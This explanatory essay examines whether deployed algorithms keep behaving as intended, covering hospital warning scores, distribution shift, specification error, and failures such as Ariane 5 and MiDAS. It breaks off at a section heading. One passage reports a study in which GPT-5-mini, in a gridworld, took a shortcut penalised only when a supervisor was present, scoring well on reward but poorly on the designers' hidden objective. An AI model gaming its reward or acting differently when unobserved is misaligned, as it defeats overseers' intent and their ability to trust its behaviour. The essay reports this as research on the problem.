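# Do algorithms stay on course once deployed? Distribution shift, specification errors and the evidence

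## What does it mean for an algorithm to stay on course?

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions for turning an input into an output. Examples include long division and a program that selects which patient on a hospital ward a nurse should check next. Developers test such programs before release, and many assume that a program that passes its tests will keep doing what they intended.

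Several fields, each with its own terms, study how that assumption can fail even when the code contains no mistakes. Software engineers separate verification, which checks a product against its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements were the right ones. Statisticians study distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. AI safety researchers study systems that satisfy their written objective without doing what its author intended.

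### A model on a hospital ward

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate sharply during their stay, and hospitals use early warning scores to find them sooner. People wrote every rule in the Modified Early Warning Score, which is simple enough for a nurse to add up by hand. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a score built by a procedure that derived the rules itself, by searching the records of 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals for patterns that came before a crisis. The records included 97 pieces of information on each patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and the time of day. The procedure builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

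That search is called training, and it produces a model, a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a person wrote. eCARTv5 takes a new patient's readings and returns a number from 0 to 100. Its builders still had to choose what the model would be trained to predict, and they picked transfer from the ward to intensive care, or death on the ward, within 24 hours. This choice is part of the specification, which is the rules, objective, reward or instructions that people use to tell a system what to do. The intended behaviour is looser, roughly "warn the staff about patients whom prompt care could help".

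The team then ran the finished model on the records of 1,769,461 admissions at 21 hospitals in four other states and compared its scores with the patients' outcomes. They summarised the result as an AUROC, which is the chance that a score from the 24 hours before a deterioration is higher than a score from some other time. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect ordering would give 1. The model reached 0.834, against 0.704 for the Modified Early Warning Score. On 205,946 later admissions, scored live as readings arrived, it reached 0.828. But only about one in eleven scores at or above 93, the level the team treated as moderate risk, came before a deterioration.

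Deployment is the use of a system on real cases after it has been built and tested. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, places deployment at the start of an operations phase that also includes monitoring and repair, because no test can cover every situation that will arise in use.

### Execution, accuracy and purpose

Suppose a hospital switches such a model on and reports a year later that it has stayed on course. The hospital could mean that the program still runs its code correctly, so the same readings always produce the number the trees imply. It could mean that the model is still as accurate as its builders found it to be before release. Or it could mean that the model serves its purpose, and patients who would have come to harm get help in time. Evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for the others.

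A program can run exactly as specified and still be wrong about the world outside the machine. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk for physicians campaigning against nuclear war, gave the example of the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland. On 5 October 1960 the station reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a proof of correctness compares a program with its designers' description of the world, but does not show whether that description is accurate. Nobody had proved the Thule program correct, but a proof would not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers had not accounted for the moon.

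*The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from tests for lactate in the blood. Doctors order the test when they are worried, so in the training data an order is associated with a high chance of sepsis. If the hospital then adopts a policy of ordering the test more often, an order no longer indicates the same chance of sepsis, and the model's predictions get worse even though its code runs as before.

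eCARTv5 showed a milder drop. Churpek and colleagues recalculated the scores for 162,335 of the live admissions from the stored records. The recalculated scores reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.817 for the live scores. Among the likely causes, the team lists staff correcting earlier entries and backdating vital signs, which made the stored records tidier than the data the model received live. The loss is tiny, and both sets of scores came from the same model and the same patients.

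Larger differences appear between hospitals. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores at seven campuses of one health system. The Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial score that hundreds of hospitals use, had an AUROC of 0.856 at one campus and 0.727 at another, where patients were older. That difference is too large for chance to explain. A model's accuracy therefore depends on the cases it is used on as well as on the model itself.

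A model can stay accurate and still fail in its purpose. Its warnings may come too late to help. The Epic index first crossed a high-risk threshold a median of one hour before the patient deteriorated, compared with eleven hours for eCARTv5. (Several of the researchers who made this comparison also developed eCARTv5.) Staff may also ignore a warning that is correct and early. Churpek and colleagues, who made the comparison, caution that good discrimination does not necessarily improve outcomes, since staff have to act on the score and the harm has to be preventable. The US Food and Drug Administration nonetheless granted clearance on the basis of their accuracy results. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) argues more generally that regulators mistake accuracy on paper for evidence of benefit.

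At Stanford Hospital, the Epic index was part of a wider routine. The program recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and, when it reached 65, alerted the patient's nurse and physician, with instructions to meet briefly and work through a checklist. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) compared patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it, reasoning that the two groups differed in little except the alert. At the threshold, the combined risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower for patients who triggered the alert (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The estimated risk of death was 0.4 points lower, but the interval ran from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 higher, so it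 is unclear whether the routine prevented any deaths. Gallo and colleagues attribute the benefit to the whole routine and do not try to isolate the score's effect. The score was one of the least accurate in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, so a mediocre score with a good routine may help patients more than an excellent one that nobody acts on, although neither study tested this directly.

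An outside observer may not be able to tell which claim has failed. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from its sepsis model because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers dataset shift as a possible explanation, in which the new disease changed the mix of patients and the model performed worse as a result. It also points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. If that is what happened, the model was still accurate but no longer served its purpose, and the hospital would have had the same reason to pause the alerts.

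### Cases, objectives and the gap between them

Four letters help distinguish these claims. P is the set of cases in training, and Q is the set of cases in use. For eCARTv5, P is ward patients in Illinois between 2006 and 2022, and Q is the patients in a hospital that uses the model. U is the measured objective, which builders calculate and report. V is what people want from the system. U(P) is the average of U over the cases in P, and U(Q), V(P) and V(Q) are defined the same way.

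Builders choose U, and a reader who sees only the final figure might not realize how much freedom they have. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per stay, the highest prediction before sepsis began, and 0.62 with every prediction counted.

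V is harder to define, partly because people want different things. A patient wants to survive, while a nurse with eight other patients also wants to avoid unnecessary calls to the bedside. Smith described a chain that starts with a public that wants peace and ends with a technician whose program must tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one, and asked whose intention a "correct" system is supposed to match. Defining V requires someone to answer that question.

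A standard test before release estimates U(P): the builders hold back some of the training data and check the model on it. Testing at other hospitals, as Churpek and colleagues did, gives an early look at something closer to Q. But the people who live with the system care about V(Q). The distance between what the test estimates and what they care about splits in two:

U(P) − V(Q) = [U(P) − U(Q)] + [U(Q) − V(Q)]

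U(Q) is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels and the equation holds for any values. The left-hand bracket is the loss from distribution shift, because the cases change while the objective stays fixed. The right-hand bracket is specification error, the difference made by replacing the measured objective with what people want on the same cases.

The loss from shift is fairly easy to measure with data from both places. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, a loss of nine points. They use the same method of adding and subtracting a middle term to divide such a loss further, according to what changed in the data.

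Specification error is hard to measure because someone must first write V down. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) did this by building toy worlds, grids of at most ten cells by ten in which a program moves about and collects reward. Each world has a reward function (U), which the program receives, and a performance function (V), which captures what the designers want and which the program never observes. Leike and colleagues call a task a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same and the difficulty has another source, such as a changed environment.

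One of their worlds has a shortcut that the designers want the program to avoid, but the reward function penalises it only when a supervisor is present. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into the same worlds without telling them what the designers wanted. In the shortcut world, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 28.09 on the reward function and 13.39 on the hidden one, where the best possible score is about 40. The difference, 14.7 points, is the specification error.

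No hospital has a hidden performance function to consult. The measured outcome for eCARTv5 includes every transfer to intensive care, and Churpek and colleagues could not separate the expected transfers from the unexpected ones. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* describes a similar problem with an older score for children, because its target, any transfer to intensive care, partly reflected clinicians' judgment, staffing and how full the unit was. Lives saved also can't be subtracted from an AUROC, because the two are on different scales. For most real systems, the equation therefore helps sort causes but can only sometimes be calculated.

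How much of the gap is attributed to each cause can depend on the order of subtraction, as an invented example shows. Let U be the share of patients for whom the model's alert, or its silence, matched the record of transfers and deaths, and let V be the share for whom it was medically right. If U(P) is 0.90, U(Q) is 0.84 and V(Q) is 0.70, the total gap of 0.20 consists of 0.06 from shift and 0.14 from specification error. Now suppose that V(P), which the equation leaves out, was 0.85. The record was then a decent stand-in for medical need during training, with U and V only 0.05 apart. It became a worse one when the intensive care unit filled up over the winter and transfers came to depend on free beds. Someone who compared U with V in the training data before moving to the new cases would attribute 0.05 to specification error and 0.15 to shift, which also adds up to 0.20. The equation above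 measures specification error among current patients, but the two causes can interact whichever order is used.

A model can also learn a goal its designers did not choose, if that goal and the intended one called for much the same behaviour in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the kind of shift that exposes this as one from training situations that mostly do not distinguish the two goals to deployment situations that mostly do. U and V may then be identical, and the whole loss falls in the shift bracket.

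Using the model can also change Q. If an alert brings a nurse to the bedside and the patient recovers, the alert counts as a false alarm, and U(Q) falls because V(Q) rose. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a model can keep its accuracy after deployment while the treatment decisions based on it leave patients worse off. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could therefore withdraw a helpful model and keep a harmful one. Strictly, Q should carry a label for the model in use, since the same ward would produce different outcomes with the alerts switched off.

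## Why expect a tested program to keep behaving, and does ordinary software do so?

The idea that a machine can only follow its orders is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have read its instructions from punched cards, but he never finished it. Ada Lovelace wrote in *Notes by the Translator* (1843) that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not originate anything. She meant to temper exaggerated hopes, but the claim is also reassuring, because a machine that originates nothing should never depart from its orders.

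She acknowledged that even if the mechanism never slipped, "the cards may give it wrong orders". She thought such mistakes much less likely than mistakes in working out the numbers by hand, partly because people could make the cards for a formula once and reuse them for any number of cases. But because the cards are reused, a mistake on them would affect every case.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected the assumption that a program will keep behaving as intended in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His main example was an IBM checkers program that reviewed past games and changed the weight it gave to features of a position, such as the number of pieces, to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who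 had programmed it. Wiener thought people could understand such machines, but might do so too late to act. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. People who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

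Arthur Samuel of IBM, the man who kept losing at checkers, replied in *Science* four months later. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that people have not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer set. His defeats did not trouble him. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his explanation that the program used no technique unknown to people and won through memory, accuracy and speed.

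Samuel was mostly addressing where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener whether anyone can foresee it in time. The bottle factory fits both claims, since every unsold bottle follows from an instruction the owner approved. Two decades later Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", but he endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That settles who is to blame when a program goes wrong, but how often programs go wrong is still an open question.

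### The assumption at its strongest

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a modern version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people in control throughout. Their argument does not assume that programs are free of mistakes. In a passage quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis, they argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They say a system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense "would fail these earlier tests".

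Trained models might also come close enough to what their makers wanted. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examines the argument that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic, and finds that it doesn't show that imperfect goals would lead to disaster. Human values already differ from person to person, so some difference between a system's goals and its makers' must be tolerable. She notes that programs trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, as a child might when drawing from memory. She says nobody knows how close is close enough.

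The modest claim worth testing is that, after release, a tested program rarely departs from its intended behaviour, and that most departures are small. People who believe this can point out that the code does not change, that it passed its tests, that products that fail are withdrawn, and that their own experience with software has been good.

### Code does not wear out

Code does not wear out with use as a brake pad does. Given the same inputs and stored data, an ordinary program will normally do tomorrow what it did today, and few other products are as consistent. But the inputs and stored data rarely stay the same, and even how long the machine has been on can affect what the program does.

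On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was there to intercept such missiles, but it failed to track this one. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure in a 1992 report to the way the system kept time. Its clock counted tenths of a second since start-up, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary notation cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third, and the computer cut the number off to fit a 24-bit register. The stored value was in effect 209,715/2,097,152, which is slightly too small:

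0.1 − 209,715/2,097,152 = 1/10,485,760, or about 0.000000095

That is the error, in seconds, for each tick of the clock. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and 100 hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks:

3,600,000 ÷ 10,485,760 ≈ 0.343 seconds

An error of a third of a second matters because, after the radar first detects an object, the software predicts where it will be next and searches only a window around that point. The GAO calculated that the window had shifted by 687 metres after 100 hours, which is how far an object moving at 2,000 metres a second travels in 0.343 seconds. After 20 hours the shift was 137 metres, already enough to put the target outside the window.

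The designers had expected crews to move the system often and run it for a few hours at a time, mainly against aircraft. The error stayed too small to matter when the system was used that way, and the code did not change between the first hour and the hundredth.

The Dhahran case is less clear-cut than people often make it sound, because engineers had changed the code before the strike. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that they had added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles, but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The software subtracts one time from another, so the errors would have largely cancelled out if both times had been equally wrong, but the change had made one of them nearly right. The fault therefore came partly from an improvement. A further correction reached Dhahran the day after the strike.

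Few programs in serious use stay unchanged for long, and the software engineer Meir Lehman thought they could not. In a 1980 paper, he described a class of programs that are fully defined by a written specification, such as one that finds the lowest common multiple of two numbers, and that stay correct once they are correct. Most software is embedded in some human activity, like a payroll program or an air traffic control system. For this software he proposed a law of continuing change, under which a program in use must be continually changed or become progressively less useful. For example, if tax rules change and nobody updates a payroll program, it will still work as designed but will calculate tax under the old rules.

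Lehman's law doesn't specify how often a program will need changing. A program that runs an old lathe may need no attention for twenty years, while one that files tax returns needs it every spring. Lehman's evidence also came from the histories of programs that people kept maintaining, beginning with an IBM operating system, so it cannot show directly how those programs would have fared without maintenance. Still, the payroll example shows, without statistics, that fixed code can be a reason to expect problems, because the code has to change when the activity does.

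### What tests and proofs cover

Engineers had tested the software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, and it had already flown successfully on Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reconstructed the failure in its report.

The unit that measured Ariane 5's position and motion ran software carried over from Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The value never came near that limit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value overflowed. The unit's computer registered an error and shut down, as its specification required. A backup unit running the same software had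 shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Several reasonable decisions led to this. The engineers had identified seven values that might overflow, but protected only four to save computing time. They reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three in range, and for Ariane 4 they were right. The routine served no purpose after lift-off and kept running only because of an old Ariane 4 requirement. Most important for the argument from testing, the parties had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit against it. When investigators simulated the real trajectory, the software failed just as it had in flight.

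In the terms set out for the hospital models, Ariane 4's flights were P and Ariane 5's were Q. Distribution shift can therefore cause errors in a few lines of hand-written arithmetic as well as in trained models. The board also recommended that software be assumed faulty until it is shown to be correct, and objected to the opposite assumption, which it found in the programme.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes similar cases involving trained systems. Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate when the company validated it but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made the tool look good on old records but didn't help it give early warning. The developers of Microsoft's Bing chatbot seem not to have expected conversations longer than a few turns, and the chatbot behaved erratically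 in long ones. Narayanan and Kapoor use these examples to explain why AI spreads slowly where safety is at stake, and they point out that the chatbot was not a highly consequential application. The sepsis tool fits less well with their account of systems proving themselves in minor roles first, since hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

Testing checks only some cases, whereas a formal proof can cover all of them. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program on the machine may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code always behave as an abstract specification requires. The proof rules out entire classes of common faults, including kernel crashes and writing past the end of a block of memory. It took about 20 person-years, including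 the time spent building tools. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the work on the proof found another 144. That ratio is a reason for caution about relying on tests alone, although the tests came early in the project.

The team listed the proof's assumptions. In 2009 these were that the hardware, the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions), the start-up code and some parts written in assembly language all worked as described. Later work extended the proof to the translated code, so on some processors nobody has to trust the compiler. The proof still does not cover information leaks through timing, such as those made possible by Spectre, a family of flaws in ordinary processors that researchers disclosed in 2018. It also covers only the kernel, so programs running on top of it can still contain errors.

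A proof might not have saved Ariane 5. To prove that the conversion never overflowed, the engineers would have needed an upper limit on horizontal velocity. If they had used Ariane 4's limit, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have been lost. Smith's objection about the Thule radar applies here too. But somebody would have had to write the limit down, and a written limit is easier to question than an unstated one. Much of the practical value of verification may come from making such assumptions explicit.

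### Who withdraws a failing program

Correcting faults after deployment is not unusual, and companies sometimes pull products before much harm is done. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could silence with a wave of the hand, after its own tests showed that they could also switch it off by accident. New curbs on trading followed the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

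A faulty program is withdrawn only if someone with the power to withdraw it has a reason to. Software makers have reduced their own reasons more than most. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that users typically have to accept terms in which the developer disclaims responsibility and any guarantee that the product is reliable or even works. Market pressure is weaker still when the people a program harms did not buy it.

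Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and flagged differences as possible fraud. Some differences arose because the system spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, including weeks the person had not worked. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked, and if no answer came, it could issue a finding of fraud with no human involved. The penalty could reach four times the disputed amount. One claimant, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

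The state's first review looked at 22,427 findings that the system had made on its own and reversed 93% of them. A fuller review, which the agency reported in August 2017, covered findings made up to August 2015:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share the agency found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
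| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

These percentages cover only fraud findings, not the much larger number of claims that the system let through. The gap between 85% and 44% also doesn't measure how much human checking helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. But a program that was wrong about most of the people it flagged for fraud ran for nearly two years, and the agency ended the fully automatic findings only after complaints and a federal lawsuit. The program's customer was the agency, which stood to collect the penalties, and the claimants had no other agency to go to.

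The state later counted MiDAS's errors, but the error rate in a British case remains uncertain. The Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to sit their English exam. It classed 97% of 58,459 tests as "suspicious", more than half of them "invalid". The Home Office, which could not check the results itself, began cancelling visas. Experts later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. Of 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, but only a fraction of those did so by disproving the cheating, so the appeals do not settle the error rate either.

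### Good experience and bad cases

Most people who use software every day find that it mostly works, and they are right to count that as evidence, though the evidence has limits. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), mocks the argument that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. Still, how a word processor worked last week is an excellent guide to how it will work next week. Such reasoning fails when conditions change from those in which the software has worked, as they did for the Ariane routine, which had a spotless record until then. Users also notice some failures, such as a frozen screen, more readily than others, such as a wrong fraud finding, which is obvious mainly to the person accused.

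In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that even critics of AI make what the paper calls the functionality assumption. Scholars and policymakers debate whether a system is fair, explainable or open to misuse, but skip the question of whether it works. For example, auditors of hiring software check that it selects people from different groups at similar rates, but rarely check that it can pick out good workers. An earlier post in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, similarly named "stuff that does not work" as the most menacing risk in AI.

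Raji and colleagues extend this criticism to people who worry about losing control of very capable AI, arguing that a system must work before it can work too well. They wrote this a few months before ChatGPT was released, and the capabilities they doubted have since improved a lot. Their argument that people should first ask whether a system works does not depend on those doubts.

To show how systems fail, they sorted real cases into four groups:

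| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | One of their cases |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No available data could support the prediction | Software meant to infer criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, careless execution or missing safeguards | Idaho's formula for disability support, whose builders had to discard two-thirds of their records |
| Post-deployment failures | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks or unplanned uses | Las Vegas police running almost half of a year's face searches on unsuitable photographs |
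| Communication failures | Sellers overstate or misdescribe the product | ScaleFactor, an "AI" bookkeeping service in which human accountants did most of the work |

Only the post-deployment failures involve a system that behaved as intended at release and later stopped doing so. The face-reading software never behaved as intended. Much of this evidence therefore counts against the belief that a released product must have passed a serious test, and less of it counts against the belief that a product that did pass one will keep behaving as intended.

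The cases also don't show how common these failures are. Raji and colleagues started from a public list of more than 800 incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the product claimed to use AI or data and its failure had caused the reported harm. This is a sound way to find out what kinds of failure exist, and a single case is enough to refute the claim that a given kind never happens. But every case was included because something went wrong, so dividing 283 by 800 gives the share of listed incidents that met the criteria, not the share of systems that fail. Calculating the latter would require the number of systems in use, which nobody knows. If the 283 failures came from 1,000 systems, more than a quarter failed, but if they came from a million, about one in 3,500 did. Unreported failures would raise either figure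 by an unknown amount.

Ariane 5 and the Patriot have the same limitation, since they are famous because they failed. MiDAS is a partial exception. The state reviewed its findings in bulk, both correct and incorrect, and could calculate an error rate, though only for one program in one state.

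## What happens when the data change after training?

The Ariane 5 software failed on a velocity that no Ariane 4 flight had produced. Trained models are more vulnerable to such problems than hand-written code, because they learn nearly everything they do from past cases. How much accuracy a model loses depends on what changed, and some changes cause no loss.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a set of cases by its joint distribution, the share of cases that combine each possible input x with each possible outcome y. For the hospital models, x is a patient's readings and y is whether the patient deteriorates. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) splits the joint distribution into two factors in two equivalent ways:

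P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given an input. The same data can also be described by P(y), which is how common each outcome is, and P(x | y), which is how common each input is among cases with a given outcome. The first pair is more convenient when the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes cancer, and the second when the outcome causes the inputs, as an infection causes a fever.

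Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. Take a model that is right on 95% of common cases and 70% of rare ones. If nine in ten cases are common, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

If half the cases in use are rare, accuracy falls to

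0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

The model handles each kind of case as well as before, but more of the cases are now the kind it handles badly.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms do not change. Suppose a warning system catches 80% of patients who will deteriorate (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90% of those who will not (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients of whom 10% deteriorate, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alarms are right. If only 2% deteriorate, it raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 14% are right. The nurses would probably conclude that the system had broken. Yet its overall accuracy has risen from 89.0% to 89.8%, because it does better on patients who stay well and there are now more of them. Its AUROC would not change, because AUROC measures how well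 the system ranks patients who deteriorate above those who do not, regardless of how many are in each group.

Under concept shift P(y | x) changes, so the same input comes to mean something else. Imagine a music-streaming service where 20% of customers have been inactive for a month. In the training data, 80% of inactive customers go on to cancel, against 10% of active ones. A model trained on this would predict that inactive customers will cancel and active ones will stay, and it would be right about

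0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88%

of customers. Then the service lets people pause their payments, and only 30% of inactive customers cancel. Accuracy falls to 78%, although the mix of active and inactive customers is the same as before. The old rule is now wrong about most inactive customers, and a model that predicted no cancellations at all would be right 86% of the time. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out the extreme case, in which every yes becomes a no. A perfect model would then be wrong every time without any change in its inputs.

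Real shifts often mix these kinds. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics consider covariate shift and label shift each too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a form of shift that combines the two.

The kinds are also hard to tell apart until the outcomes are known. In the hospital example, the share of patients with an alarm fell from 17% to 11.4%. A hospital that assumed label shift would correctly infer from this that 2% of its patients were deteriorating. If it assumed covariate shift, it would reason that alarms were still right 47.1% of the time and that 2.4% of patients without an alarm were still deteriorating, which gives

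0.114 × 47.1% + 0.886 × 2.4% ≈ 7.5%

Both assumptions are consistent with the same alarms, but they lead to estimates of the number of sick patients that differ almost fourfold. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* treats this as a general limit, stating that under the paper's own assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift.

### How much can a shift hurt?

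A simple upper limit applies to every kind of shift. Let the loss on each case be a number from 0 to 1, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is the error rate. When the cases change from P to Q, the average loss changes by

the sum, over all cases, of [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)] × loss(x, y)

This sum is largest if the loss is 1 on every case that has become more common and 0 on every case that has become rarer. It then equals the total probability that the first group has gained, which is the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of cases. The error rate therefore cannot rise by more than this distance, and by the same argument it cannot fall by more.

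In the covariate example, the rare cases' share of the data rose by 40 percentage points. If nothing changed within each group, the distance is 0.4, and accuracy could have fallen from 92.5% to as low as 52.5%. It fell by only ten points because the model's accuracy on the two groups differed by 25 points, and 0.4 × 25 = 10.

The limit is often too loose to be useful. Suppose a clinic's new camera leaves a faint mark in the corner of every image. No old image has the mark, so the distance is 1, the largest possible value. The limit then permits any error rate, even for a model whose output does not depend on that corner. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, add that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions.

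They replaced it with a distance that counts only the differences that matter to the type of model in use. Let H be the set of rules that training could produce, such as all linear rules. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the cases in P and some share of the cases in Q. Let D be the largest difference between those two shares for any pair of rules. Leaving aside an allowance for sampling error, their bound is

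error on Q ≤ error on P + D + λ

Here λ is the lowest combined error, on P plus on Q, that any single rule in H can reach. The proof compares the model with that best joint rule:

1. The model's error on Q is at most the joint rule's error on Q plus the share of Q on which the two disagree.
2. By the definition of D, they disagree on Q at most D more often than on P.
3. They can disagree on a case in P only if one of them is wrong about it, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors on P.

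Adding these up gives the bound.

Unlike total variation, D can be estimated from a sample, and the sample needs only inputs, not outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related distance by training a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. The worse this model does, the smaller the estimated distance. The camera's mark does not affect D if no rule in H can use it.

Calculating λ does require outcomes from Q. In the streaming example the inputs did not change, so D is zero. Among rules that look only at whether a customer is active, the best joint rule is still the original one, with errors of 12% and 22%, which add up to a λ of 0.34. The bound is then 0.12 + 0.34 = 0.46, and it holds because the true error is 0.22. But no one could have calculated it without knowing which customers had cancelled.

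The theorem's allowance for sampling error is also large. For a linear rule with only nine inputs, bringing it below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 445,000 cases from each of P and Q. Neural networks are far more flexible and would need many more. The theorem is more useful for explaining why some models transfer well than for predicting the accuracy of a particular one.

### Shifts that do no harm

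Under covariate shift, the change in accuracy is the sum of [Q(x) − P(x)] × (accuracy on x). The gains and losses in probability cancel, so the sum is zero if the model is equally accurate on the cases that became more common and those that became rarer. If the model in the example were also 95% accurate on rare cases, changing the mix of cases would not affect its accuracy. Because it is less accurate on rare cases, its accuracy would rise from 92.5% to 95% if they disappeared.

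A change in something that does not affect the model's output, such as the mark in the corner, is also harmless. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the share of alarms that are correct changes. Even after concept shift, a rule can still be as accurate as any other. If 60% of inactive customers cancelled instead of 80%, accuracy would fall from 88% to 84%, but cancellation would still be the best prediction for them, so retraining would produce the same rule.

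The size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that a fault may blank out a whole group of columns with little effect, while a slightly out-of-date value in another column may do serious damage. Some shifts are also routine. The same team's earlier paper, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), gives the example of holiday patterns, which recur every year.

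### Reweighting the old cases

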